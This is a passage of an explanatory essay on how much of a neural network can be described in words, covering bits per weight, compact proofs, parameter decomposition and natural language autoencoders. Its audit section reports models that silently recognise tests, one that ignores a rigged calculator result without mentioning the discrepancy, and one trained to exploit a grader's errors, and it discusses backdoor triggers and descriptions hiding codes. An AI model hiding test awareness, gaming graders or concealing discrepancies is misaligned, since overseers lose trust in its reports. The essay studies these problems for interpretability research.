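Information theorists measure descriptions in bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An efficient code uses short messages for what the reader expects and long ones for surprises. If the reader gives x a probability of p(x), its description length is

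L(x) = −log₂ p(x)

The length of a description depends on what the reader already expects. Suppose a frost alarm fires below some whole number of degrees from 0 to 7. A reader who knows this and considers all eight numbers equally likely needs 3 bits to learn that the number is 3. A gardener who already thinks there is an even chance that it is 3 needs only 1 bit. Someone who knows the architecture but has no idea which numbers to expect needs the whole file, which is 32 bits for two 16-bit numbers.

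Kolmogorov complexity replaces the reader's expectations with a computer. It is the length of the shortest program that makes the computer output x:

K(x) = min { |p| : f(p) = x }

Here f is the computer, p is a program and |p| is the program's length in bits. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of results. No method can calculate K for every x, so researchers use compression to find upper limits. The definition also ignores how long the program takes to run, so the weights of a self-taught Go program count as simple, however long the training takes.

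If the reader already has another file, θ, the program can make use of it:

K(x | θ) = min { |p| : f(p, θ) = x }

For instance, someone who has the original version of a fine-tuned network only needs to know what has changed. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, define memorisation by comparing the length of a text's description with and without access to the network. If access shortens the description by 100 bits, the network holds 100 bits of information about the text. They estimate the lengths from the probabilities the network assigns to the text, using the formula for L.

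### Bits per weight

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated short biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, so a date carries about 16 bits. The other facts and the choice of pronoun bring the total to about 48 bits per person, not counting the name. The city of work adds no information because it follows from the employer.

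They trained language models on the biographies and used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must be storing. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per weight, across a wide range of sizes and designs. A GPT-2 model trained on each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per weight. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each lost nothing, but rounding them to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits of knowledge per weight.

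Useless training text reduced capacity more. When it made up seven eighths of the data, the models' capacity for useful facts fell to a twentieth, even though each of those facts appeared 100 times in training. With a special marker in front of the useful texts, capacity fell only by half. A model can therefore store two bits per weight under good conditions, but may store less if trained on ordinary web pages.

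Morris and colleagues used random strings to rule out any contribution from general patterns, since knowing one random string does not help to predict another. Each string has 64 items drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They trained GPT-style models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights on larger and larger collections of strings. The amount a model memorised rose with the size of the collection and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million weights, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings.

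The usual summary of these results is 3.6 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues found an average of 3.5 bits with 16-bit arithmetic and 3.8 with 32-bit arithmetic, so doubling the storage per weight added only 9 percent to what the models could hold. They regard the figures as lower limits, because training may not have found the best possible weights.

Later estimates vary with the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same approach to random labels and got about 0.8 bits per weight. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) used random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and looked for the smallest model that could get every one right. They trained the models on each fact up to 40,000 times. On the six largest sets of facts, these smallest models stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per weight, close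 to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

However, almost all the weights in the larger of these models were in the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each word. Outside the table, 4,617 weights were enough for the largest set, which had 49,920 facts. Basareh and colleagues found that the number of weights needed outside the table grew much more slowly than the number of facts, and they dispute earlier claims that the two grow in proportion. They don't know whether this continues beyond the small models they tested.

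*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the link between weights and facts as reliable enough to estimate how many weights a closed model has from the facts it can recall.

### The same information in English

At 2 bits each, 8 billion weights hold 16 billion bits, an eighth of the file's size at 16 bits per weight. For comparison, Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, based on how well people could guess the next letter of a text. At one bit per character, a text of 20,000 words, or about 120,000 characters with spaces, carries about 120,000 bits.

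It would therefore take about 130,000 such texts to hold 16 billion bits. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would finish them in about 61 years. Across the range of estimates, the number of texts runs from about 50,000 at 0.8 bits per weight to about 250,000 at 3.8.

These figures assume that every bit of the text conveys something about the network, but ordinary prose uses many of its bits on wording. A sample biography in Allen-Zhu and Li's paper takes about 330 characters to convey 48 bits of facts. At that rate, 16 billion bits would fill more than 900,000 texts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, 20.5 billion words in total, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a well-trained model with 7 billion weights could hold.

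No summary of ordinary length can contain all of this information. A list of 100 million sentences like "Anya Forger was born on October 2, 1996" would be clear but very long, like a telephone directory.

The description can be much shorter if its reader can look up the facts elsewhere. Suppose the reader has a reference work with 100 million facts of 14 bits each, and the network has stored 90 percent of them. Writing out the stored facts would take about 1.3 billion bits. Marking which facts the network lacks would take about 47 million bits, less than a twentieth as much.

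The number of bits is also a poor guide to their importance. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly outputs 2 to the power of 100, which may have memorised the answer or may be able to calculate it. A rule for multiplying numbers takes few bits but can be used to answer an unlimited number of questions.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they had no capacity left, then relied more on patterns that many passages share. An 8-billion-weight model trained on 60 terabytes of text is far past that point. At one bit per character, the text contains 60 trillion bits, about 2,000 times what the weights could hold even at 3.6 bits each. Much of what such a model stores must therefore be general patterns, which may not separate into sentences as neatly as facts such as birthdays do.

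### Proofs as a test of an explanation

Explaining how a network works out an answer is different from listing the facts it stores. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure how much work such an explanation takes. It is based on the idea that someone who understands a network should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input.

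Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks were right 99.92 percent of the time on average. One sentence describes how they all work: the network gives much more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, in about 0.01 percent of cases.

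A proof here is a calculation that takes the weights and returns an accuracy the network is certain to reach. Wherever the explanation leaves something unspecified, the calculation uses the worst case. Gross and colleagues devised 102 such proofs, including the following three.

| Proof | What it uses from the explanation | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing; it runs all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
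| Medium | The network has three separate paths, and the order of the numbers hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Short | In addition, attention depends almost entirely on how large a number is | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the shorter proofs guarantee less of that accuracy. Other proofs of about the same length as the short one guarantee only about 30 percent, and two guarantee practically nothing. Among proofs of equal length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, so the method favors accurate explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for judging any explanation of a mechanism, however researchers arrived at the explanation.

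The guarantees get worse because of what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, small contributions from the weights in which they could find no pattern. The table of attention scores consists almost entirely of one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, so dropping everything else from the finished table causes only a small error. But that table is the product of four smaller ones, and multiplying them out takes many operations. When Gross and colleagues instead simplified each of the four separately and assumed that the leftovers combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

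Suppose 100 leftovers each push an output up or down by 1. If their directions are random, the total will usually be between −20 and 20, but in the worst case it is 100. A proof can use the smaller range only if it shows why the leftovers do not all push the same way. In a network with many layers, the worst case for one layer is the starting point for the next, so the calculated error can grow very quickly. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the real errors stay small.

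The one-sentence description of these networks is still true and predicts their answers almost perfectly, but it gives no assurance that the small irregularities are harmless. After some testing, a hospital could rely on such a sentence to know how a network usually behaves, but not to guarantee how it will behave for every possible patient. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to settle for estimates of what typically happens.

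They wrote their proofs by hand for single-layer networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to derive such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but describes many layers with one list of features. For a language model with 33 million weights, the errors were too large for the method to guarantee anything about the whole model, but it did give a meaningful limit within a single layer.

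Interaction between features is one source of error, and training the crosscoder to avoid it helped. With this training, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserved about 60 percent of a layer's contribution, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary crosscoder. Training more strongly against interaction made the crosscoder worse at reproducing the original activations.

### Splitting the weights into parts

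Features describe activations but don't explain how the weights produce them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, tried to shorten the description of the weights themselves. Their method, parameter decomposition, splits the weights into parts that add up to the original weights. It looks for parts that are as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input.

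For example, a table of four weights with rows (4, 2) and (2, 4) is the sum of one table with rows (3, 3) and (3, 3) and another with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The second table contributes nothing when the two inputs are equal, and the first contributes nothing when they are opposite, such as 1 and −1. If the network only receives inputs of these two kinds, "one part responds to the sum of the inputs and the other to their difference" is a better description than the four numbers.

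Braun and colleagues expect knowledge to be stored in the same way. If a network has learned that the sky is blue, one part of its weights, possibly spread over several layers, should hold that fact, and deleting that part should not change the network's outputs on inputs about anything else. They tested the method on three kinds of toy network with known mechanisms, and it recovered those mechanisms with small errors. But each part was as large as the whole network, so the method needed too much computing power for bigger networks.

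*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a version that takes less computation to a language model with 67 million weights. It left out the tables that convert words to numbers and back, and split the rest into about 10,000 parts. The model needs 205 of these on average to process each word or word fragment. Many of the parts have a recognisable role. At 20 words per part, describing all of them would take about 200,000 words, or ten of the 20,000-word texts. Describing only the parts needed for one word or fragment would take about 4,100 words on average.

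This short description loses a lot. Keeping only the parts that the method judged necessary at each point raised the model's average prediction error from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02. Models improve slowly late in training, so even this small increase left the reduced model no better than the original had been after 8 to 12 percent of its training. With all 10,000 parts in place, the model still only matched the original at 82 percent of its training, because the parts do not quite add up to the original weights.

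The parts also had to pass a stricter test, because some decompositions reproduce the outputs without explaining anything. For example, one could invent a separate part for every training example that gives the right output for that example alone, but this would be a look-up table, from which we could learn nothing about new inputs. To rule this out, Bushnaq and colleagues require that the supposedly unnecessary parts can be removed in any combination without changing the output. Their decomposition only partly meets this requirement. The removals found by a brief search for the most harmful combination left the output partly sensible, but those found by a longer search changed it beyond recognition.

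In one experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues edited a single part so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter "o". The edit worked, although they admit that they chose an easy case. An adapter trained on 947 examples had the same effect and disturbed the model's other outputs less.

They also drew diagrams of how strongly the parts influence one another. These diagrams leave out the rules that connect the parts, so a reader who had only a diagram could not calculate the model's output and would fail a round-trip test.

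It is also unclear which description should be short. Bushnaq and colleagues minimise the parts of the weights in use, but they want a short account of the computation, and they know of no general way to measure how simple a computation is. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) try to supply some of the missing theory in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They treat explanation as a trade-off between faithfulness and complexity, and derive a condition under which compressing a network's structure also makes explanations of it more concise for people.

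### Networks built to be easier to describe

Developers can also train a network to have a short description from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections, and then removed everything a particular task did not require. GPT-6 Astra's Breakout player, in which 96 percent of the weights are zero, is easy to read for a similar reason.

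One of the OpenAI tasks is to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that remained is simple enough to describe in one sentence. Early units detect the opening mark and whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the quotation.

Making the weights sparser gave circuits that were easier to understand but made the models worse at predicting text. Larger models offered a better trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while a language model considered small today has billions. They had only preliminary results on using the method to explain existing models. For now, a hospital that wanted a sparse network would probably have to replace the one it has and accept more mistakes from a network of the same size.

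## How much of a model's internal state survives translation into words

Estimates in bits show how long a complete description would have to be, but not how much an actual description conveys. Researchers have tested the latter mostly on activations. An activation occurs at one moment while the model processes a particular text, so they can check a description of the activation against that text.

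### What an activation shows about the weights

A network produces its activations by applying its weights to an input, so testing whether words can describe the activations also indirectly tests whether they can describe the weights. If words could not convey what the weights produce from one sentence, they could hardly convey what the weights would produce from every sentence.

Success with one activation proves much less, because different weights can produce the same activation. At 1 degree the frost alarm's total is 2, which could come from a weight of −1 and a bias of 3, or from a weight of 1 and a bias of 1. The second pair makes an alarm that fires above −1 degrees. At 10 degrees the totals are −7 and 11, so a second reading is enough to distinguish the two alarms. A language model has billions of weights, and much of what they store has no noticeable effect on any particular text.

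### Naming neurons and features

In 2023 researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to translate the activations of units in GPT-2 XL, an older model, into words and back. They showed GPT-4 passages of text marked with a single unit's activations, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the unit responds to. GPT-4 then predicted, from the explanation alone, how active the unit would be at each word of a passage. The researchers scored each explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

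The researchers did this for 307,200 units. Just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more, and the great majority scored poorly. Information can be lost even when the correlation is perfect, because correlation ignores scale. For example, predictions of 0, 5 and 10 correlate perfectly with real activations of 0, 1 and 2.

A likely reason for the low scores is that a single unit often takes part in several features. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem by splitting the activation into features, which can be described instead of units, but the features do not add up exactly to the original activation. Suppose the learned list contains only the cooking direction, (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (3.4, 3.8). The strength of the cooking feature is 2.72 + 2.28 = 5, so the autoencoder rebuilds the activation as (4, 3). No feature in the list describes the leftover, (−0.6,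 0.8). It accounts for only 4 percent of the activation's squared length, but later layers may still depend on it.

In 2024 researchers at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. This loss occurs before anyone names the features. A list of names loses more information, because a name such as "Golden Gate Bridge" does not specify exactly when the feature is active.

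Both methods are still in use, usually together. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced new sparse autoencoders for eight recent open models in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the blog of the interpretability website Neuronpedia. A language model labels each feature by looking for a pattern in the texts that activate it most. Lin and Chanin complain that this can be expensive, and that the labels depend on the wording of the instructions and the choice of examples.

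### A verbaliser and a reconstructor

Natural language autoencoders replace the list of features with free text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic build one from three copies of the same language model. One copy, the target, stays unchanged and supplies the activations.

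Another copy becomes the verbaliser. It receives fixed instructions with a gap, where the researchers insert the activation in place of the numbers for an ordinary word. The verbaliser then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens (words or fragments of words).

The remaining copy becomes the reconstructor, which reads only the description and outputs a list of numbers as long as the original activation. It needs only the layers up to the one the activation came from, so it is smaller than the verbaliser. For Google's Gemma 3 model, Hugging Face's download page *NLA Models* lists a verbaliser with 27 billion weights and a reconstructor with 19 billion.

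At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because the model has never received one of its own activations in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both copies some initial training. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser learns to produce Claude's answer from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from Claude's answer. Claude is given only the text, so its answers are guesses about the activation.

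The joint training then repeats four steps:

1. The target processes a text, and the researchers record one of its activations.
2. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the activation.
3. The reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each description.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors, and makes the verbaliser more likely to write the kind of description that led to small errors.

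Training penalises the verbaliser for drifting far from its earlier way of writing, but nothing rewards a description for being true or even readable. In early trials without the warm start, some verbalisers ended up writing garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving.

### The fraction of variance explained

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

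FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − m|²)

Here h is an original activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, m is the mean of the original activations, and |…|² is the sum of the squared differences. A reconstructor that ignores the text and always outputs the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

For example, take four activations with two numbers each, whose mean is (0, 0):

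| Original | Rebuilt from text | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | (−0.4, 0.2) | 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | (0.2, −0.4) | 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4 | 1 |

The average error is 0.3 and the average distance is 1, so the FVE is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Claude Opus 4.6 had an FVE of about 0.61, lower than the smaller Claude models Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5. Among open models, Gemma 3's FVE rose from 0.38 to 0.71 after a day and a half of training on 16 powerful processors, and Qwen2.5-7B's reached 0.75.

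Figures for the fraction of variance explained (FVE) may not be comparable across research groups. StefanHex, a researcher writing online, warns that people calculate it in different ways. Suppose half the activations lie at a squared distance of 1 from the mean and have an error of 0.5, while the other half lie at a squared distance of 9 and have an error of 0.9. Dividing the average error by the average squared distance gives an FVE of 1 − 0.7/5 = 0.86. Dividing each error by its own squared distance and then averaging gives 1 − (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.7.

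The score also depends on the reconstructor's similarity to the target. The reconstructor starts as a copy of most of the target, so it can work out from a hint much of what the target would have computed. If the description mentions a rhyming poem about a rabbit, the reconstructor can supply the typical activations for such a poem, which a person reading the same description could not do.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also checked whether another language model could use the descriptions to answer questions about the original text or predict the target's behaviour. Its answers improved during training, though sometimes only a little. In one classification test, accuracy with descriptions from Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent. The Opus 4.6 descriptions did best on four of the five tests, even though they had the lowest FVE. The researchers caution against comparing the models,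 which differ in other ways too.

### What the audits found

Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders to look for problems in its models before releasing them. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written in English. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before anything in the message suggested it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that the training data contained questions translated into English with answers still in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data. This is good evidence that the descriptions contained something true, because the search didn't rely on the autoencoder.

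In another case, the model had to use a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. Researchers then traced how its features influenced one another and found a feature for numbers ending in 91 that was already active while the model was reading the question.

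Editing a description can also change what the model does. At the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description of Opus 4.6's activation mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to complete the rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description and altered related words to match. They rebuilt activations from both versions, scaled up the difference and added it to the real activation. The next line then ended with "mouse" or "house" in about half the attempts. Replacing the real activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not change the rhyme, though it did in Haiku 3.5 at a different layer. The description therefore captured something that affected the rhyme, but the rebuilt activation was not an adequate substitute for the real one.

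In the audits, the researchers also looked for signs that a model had recognised a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, in 16 percent of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, and in less than 1 percent of real conversations. The researchers read descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the response if any description mentioned a test.

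Nobody can check these figures directly, because there is no independent record of what the model represented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the figures tended to fall when they made the test questions more realistic, and rose when they pushed the activations in a direction associated with being tested. They conclude that the figures are useful for comparing situations, but should not be read as the probability that a model recognises a test. In one test, the method found fewer signs of recognition than appeared in the model's own written reasoning, because the 50 points missed the few sentences that mentioned a test.

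The most demanding trial used a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the known errors of an automatic grader. As a result, the model had odd habits, such as putting chocolate into recipes. An AI auditor had to work out why the model had these habits without access to the training data. It succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3 percent with other tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not what connected them.

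Some of that success may have come from the verbaliser's own weights. The verbaliser was a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had already learned from the invented research paper that described the grader's errors. Some of its descriptions named the university in that paper. The information would be useful to an auditor wherever it came from, but it might not have been in the activation.

### Invented details and other limits

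The descriptions often contain false details. For the carrot poem, one quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which are not in the poem. For a text about the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, another named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were also more likely to be true.

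The reconstructor is only weakly useful for finding the false statements. Deleting a true statement from a description usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but individual texts had many exceptions. The share of false statements also stayed about the same during joint training, while the FVE rose.

Anyone can catch an invented quotation by looking at the original text, but a statement about what the model was planning or had recognised is much harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see no reason to assume that the verbaliser is more reliable on such statements. They recommend treating a description as a source of hypotheses to test by other means.

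The verbaliser is itself a full language model, so it can also infer things from an activation that the target model did not. Its description does not distinguish these inferences from what the activation contained.

Other information may be missing from the text. Researchers can train a model to behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger, and the model may be unable to name the trigger even when other tools can detect it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not know how often this happens. The descriptions also do not explain the mechanism by which one activation leads to the next.

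The choice of layer also affects what the descriptions include. In the Haiku trial, an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network produced text about the grader's errors. One trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned some of the habits but not the errors. Each activation takes hundreds of tokens to describe, so the researchers found it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

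### Good reconstruction from false statements

The main objection to natural language autoencoders is that a description can lead to a good reconstruction without being true. In 2026 another group of researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code, changing only the guesses that Claude supplies for the warm start.

The researchers first added the same sentence to every guess: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser learned to add it to every description, but it disappeared within the first eighth of joint training. A sentence that appears every time carries no information about the activation, and it takes up space the verbaliser could use for something helpful. They then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves. Joint training removed nearly all of this too.

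The result was different when the researchers asked Claude for statements that were related to the text but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers trained one autoencoder on these false guesses and another on ordinary ones. For 1,000 new texts, Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of the statements in each autoencoder's descriptions were true of the text.

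| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True statements after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True statements after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false guesses made statements that were 99.3 percent false, but it scored almost the same as the ordinary version. The scores alone therefore could not show which autoencoder's descriptions were more accurate. The ordinary version's descriptions were not very accurate either, and joint training made them less accurate while improving the reconstruction.

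The model was small and the researchers used a fifth as many training documents as Anthropic, so their figures may not apply to larger models. Anthropic's descriptions for Opus 4.6 were true more often. About 64 percent of their statements about theme were true, as were 28 percent of those that named someone or something and 24 percent of those about other details. But the FVE for Opus 4.6 was 0.61, lower than the 0.70 for the ordinary Qwen version.

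Both sets of figures measure whether the statements are true of the text the model was reading, not whether they are true of the activation. The statement that a recipe mentions salt in its first line can be true of the text even if the activation 2,000 words later has kept no trace of it. The warm start makes this a serious concern, because it teaches the verbaliser to write what Claude would expect a model to represent. The verbaliser then resembles the human simulator in Christiano and colleagues' example, which predicts what a person would believe instead of reporting what the network represents.

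### How wording carries information that its meaning does not

A verbaliser for the frost alarm could write "roses are red" when the total is 2 and "violets are blue" when it is −7. A reconstructor trained alongside it could learn to turn the first sentence back into 2 and the second into −7. The reconstruction would be perfect, but neither sentence is about temperature, and a person who had not seen the code would learn nothing from them.

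Sentences that seem relevant can also contain a code. Suppose a verbaliser writes "a text about wolves" whenever the text is about dogs, and "a text about lions" whenever it is about cats. Both descriptions are false, but a reconstructor that has learned this pattern can always recover the right animal. Sentence order, the choice between synonyms, and spelling mistakes can carry information in the same way.

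The false descriptions of Qwen's activations probably worked partly like this, since they often came close to the right theme. They also usually got one detail right, the last word or word fragment Qwen had read, even when Claude was asked for nonsense. An autoencoder trained only on the last paragraph of each guess, which deals with that word or fragment, reached an FVE of 0.67, so most of the score may come from a small part of the text.

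Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their descriptions for hidden codes by rewording them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly. This is good evidence against codes that depend on word choice or order, but it cannot rule out descriptions that are false in a consistent way. For example, a reconstructor that had learned to map descriptions of wolves to activations about dogs could still do so after translation, because "a text about wolves" is still about wolves in French.

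Another experiment gives some reason to think that the codes, if there are any, are not entirely private. A simple mathematical map converted 45 feature directions from Qwen into the corresponding directions in Gemma, and Gemma's verbaliser described them. Its descriptions resembled those of Qwen's verbaliser much more than descriptions of random directions did. Two verbalisers that had each invented an arbitrary code would be unlikely to agree, but these two might share habits that they learned from the same kind of guesses by Claude.

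The reconstructor does worse with descriptions from other systems. When Lin and Chanin gave it ordinary labels for features, its output almost always matched the directions of those features very poorly. They suspect a flaw in their method, since a feature's direction is not a typical activation. The reconstructor may also rely on the particular wording used by the system it is paired with.

A fairer test of a description would use a reader who did not train with the verbaliser. A hospital could give the descriptions to its engineers and see whether they predict the network's mistakes better than colleagues who have only the patients' records. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to such a test by putting questions to a separate language model. But they admit that a model with the full original text would probably have done well on the same questions, so the tests do not show that anyone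 needs the descriptions.

### Which activations a model can put into words

Another approach is to look inside the model for content it could put into words itself. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this for several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the model's activation space for each token in its vocabulary. Pushing an activation in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token at that point or later.

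The calculation measures how a small change in an activation affects the final layer, and averages this effect over 1,000 texts:

J = average of (change in the final activation / small change in the activation h)

scores = W × J × h

Here J is a table of effects, and W is the model's own table for turning its final activation into a score for every token. If we ignore a rescaling step, the highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce.

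The averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text. Suppose raising one of the numbers in h by 0.1 raises the score for "cold" by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another. The effects per unit are 3 and 1, which average 2, so the lens links this number to "cold". If they were 3 and −3, they would average 0 and the lens would show no link.

The lens can find words that appear in neither the model's input nor its output. When the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, before the model answers 8. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

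About 25 of these directions are active at a time, and only from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end. Gurnee and colleagues call this limited set of contents a workspace, after a theory of how the human brain makes information available for speech and reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, wrote a commentary on the study at Anthropic's invitation, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They say the study was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions.

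### How much lies outside the workspace

The workspace accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in the activations, after allowing for what random directions would explain. The lens used to measure this includes only a few directions, each tied to a single token. The result is consistent with an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 for natural language autoencoders, because their descriptions use whole sentences that can cover grammar, style and what is likely to come next, and the reconstructor can fill in a great deal from what it learned in training.

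The small share of the model's internal state in the workspace also includes much of what the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues took the activations that represent a concept, such as a sport, and separated the part in the workspace from the rest. The workspace part made up only 6 or 7 percent of the variation. They then asked the model to think of something in a category and name it, and swapped one concept for another at every token of the text. When they swapped only the workspace part, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped only the rest.

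This shows a weakness in using the fraction of variance explained to judge a description. A description could preserve 93 percent of the variation in a concept and still lose nearly everything that lets the model name it, while one that preserved only the other 7 percent could be far more useful for predicting what the model will say.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the most active contents of the workspace. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, and that it classified the sentiment of texts and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But it answered almost none of the questions that required an unstated intermediate step, and its summaries were worse than those of a much smaller intact model.

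A model can use the same information both inside and outside the workspace. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

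Words might still capture more than a tenth of an activation, because the lens misses concepts that lack a single-token name. It shows "prompt injection", a kind of attack on language models, only as two separate words. It also omits how concepts relate to one another. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a statement or a question, much as "kill" and "humans" could belong to opposite instructions in Chalmers's example. Some of the lens's readings make no sense, and in the early layers Gurnee and colleagues cannot tell whether there is little to report or the lens fails to detect what is there. Much of what they found outside the workspace concerns grammar and similar routine matters, for which linguists already have words.

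One experiment shows that a model can use information without having it ready to report. The model read a passage whose lines were all roughly the same length and continued it, breaking its own lines in about the right place. No numbers appeared in the lens, so the model was keeping to the length without a reportable count. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46 characters, and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty points in the passage. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65, but the same swap did not affect where the model broke its lines. Here, asking was enough to put the line length into a form the model could report. Gurnee and colleagues cannot yet predict which other tasks will use the workspace.

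## What can be read directly from the weights

The methods that describe activations in words all need an input to run. They can't help a hospital that is worried about a kind of patient the network has never been tested on, because the relevant activations have never occurred. But the weights already determine what the network would do with such a patient, so several groups of researchers have tried to produce descriptions directly from the weights.

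A description can be correct even if its writer learned little from the weights. Suppose the pair "−1, 3" comes from a garden thermometer, and someone writes "fires below 3 degrees, probably to warn of frost". The direction and the threshold come from the weights, but "degrees" and "frost" come from what the writer knows about such thermometers. A neighbour who had never seen the weights could write the same sentence after watching the thermometer's alarm for a winter. Experiments on reading weights therefore have to separate three possible sources of a description: the weights, the writer's prior knowledge, and the network's observed behaviour.

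### Models that describe their own fine-tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, chose the easier task of describing how fine-tuning has changed a model. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, has four steps:

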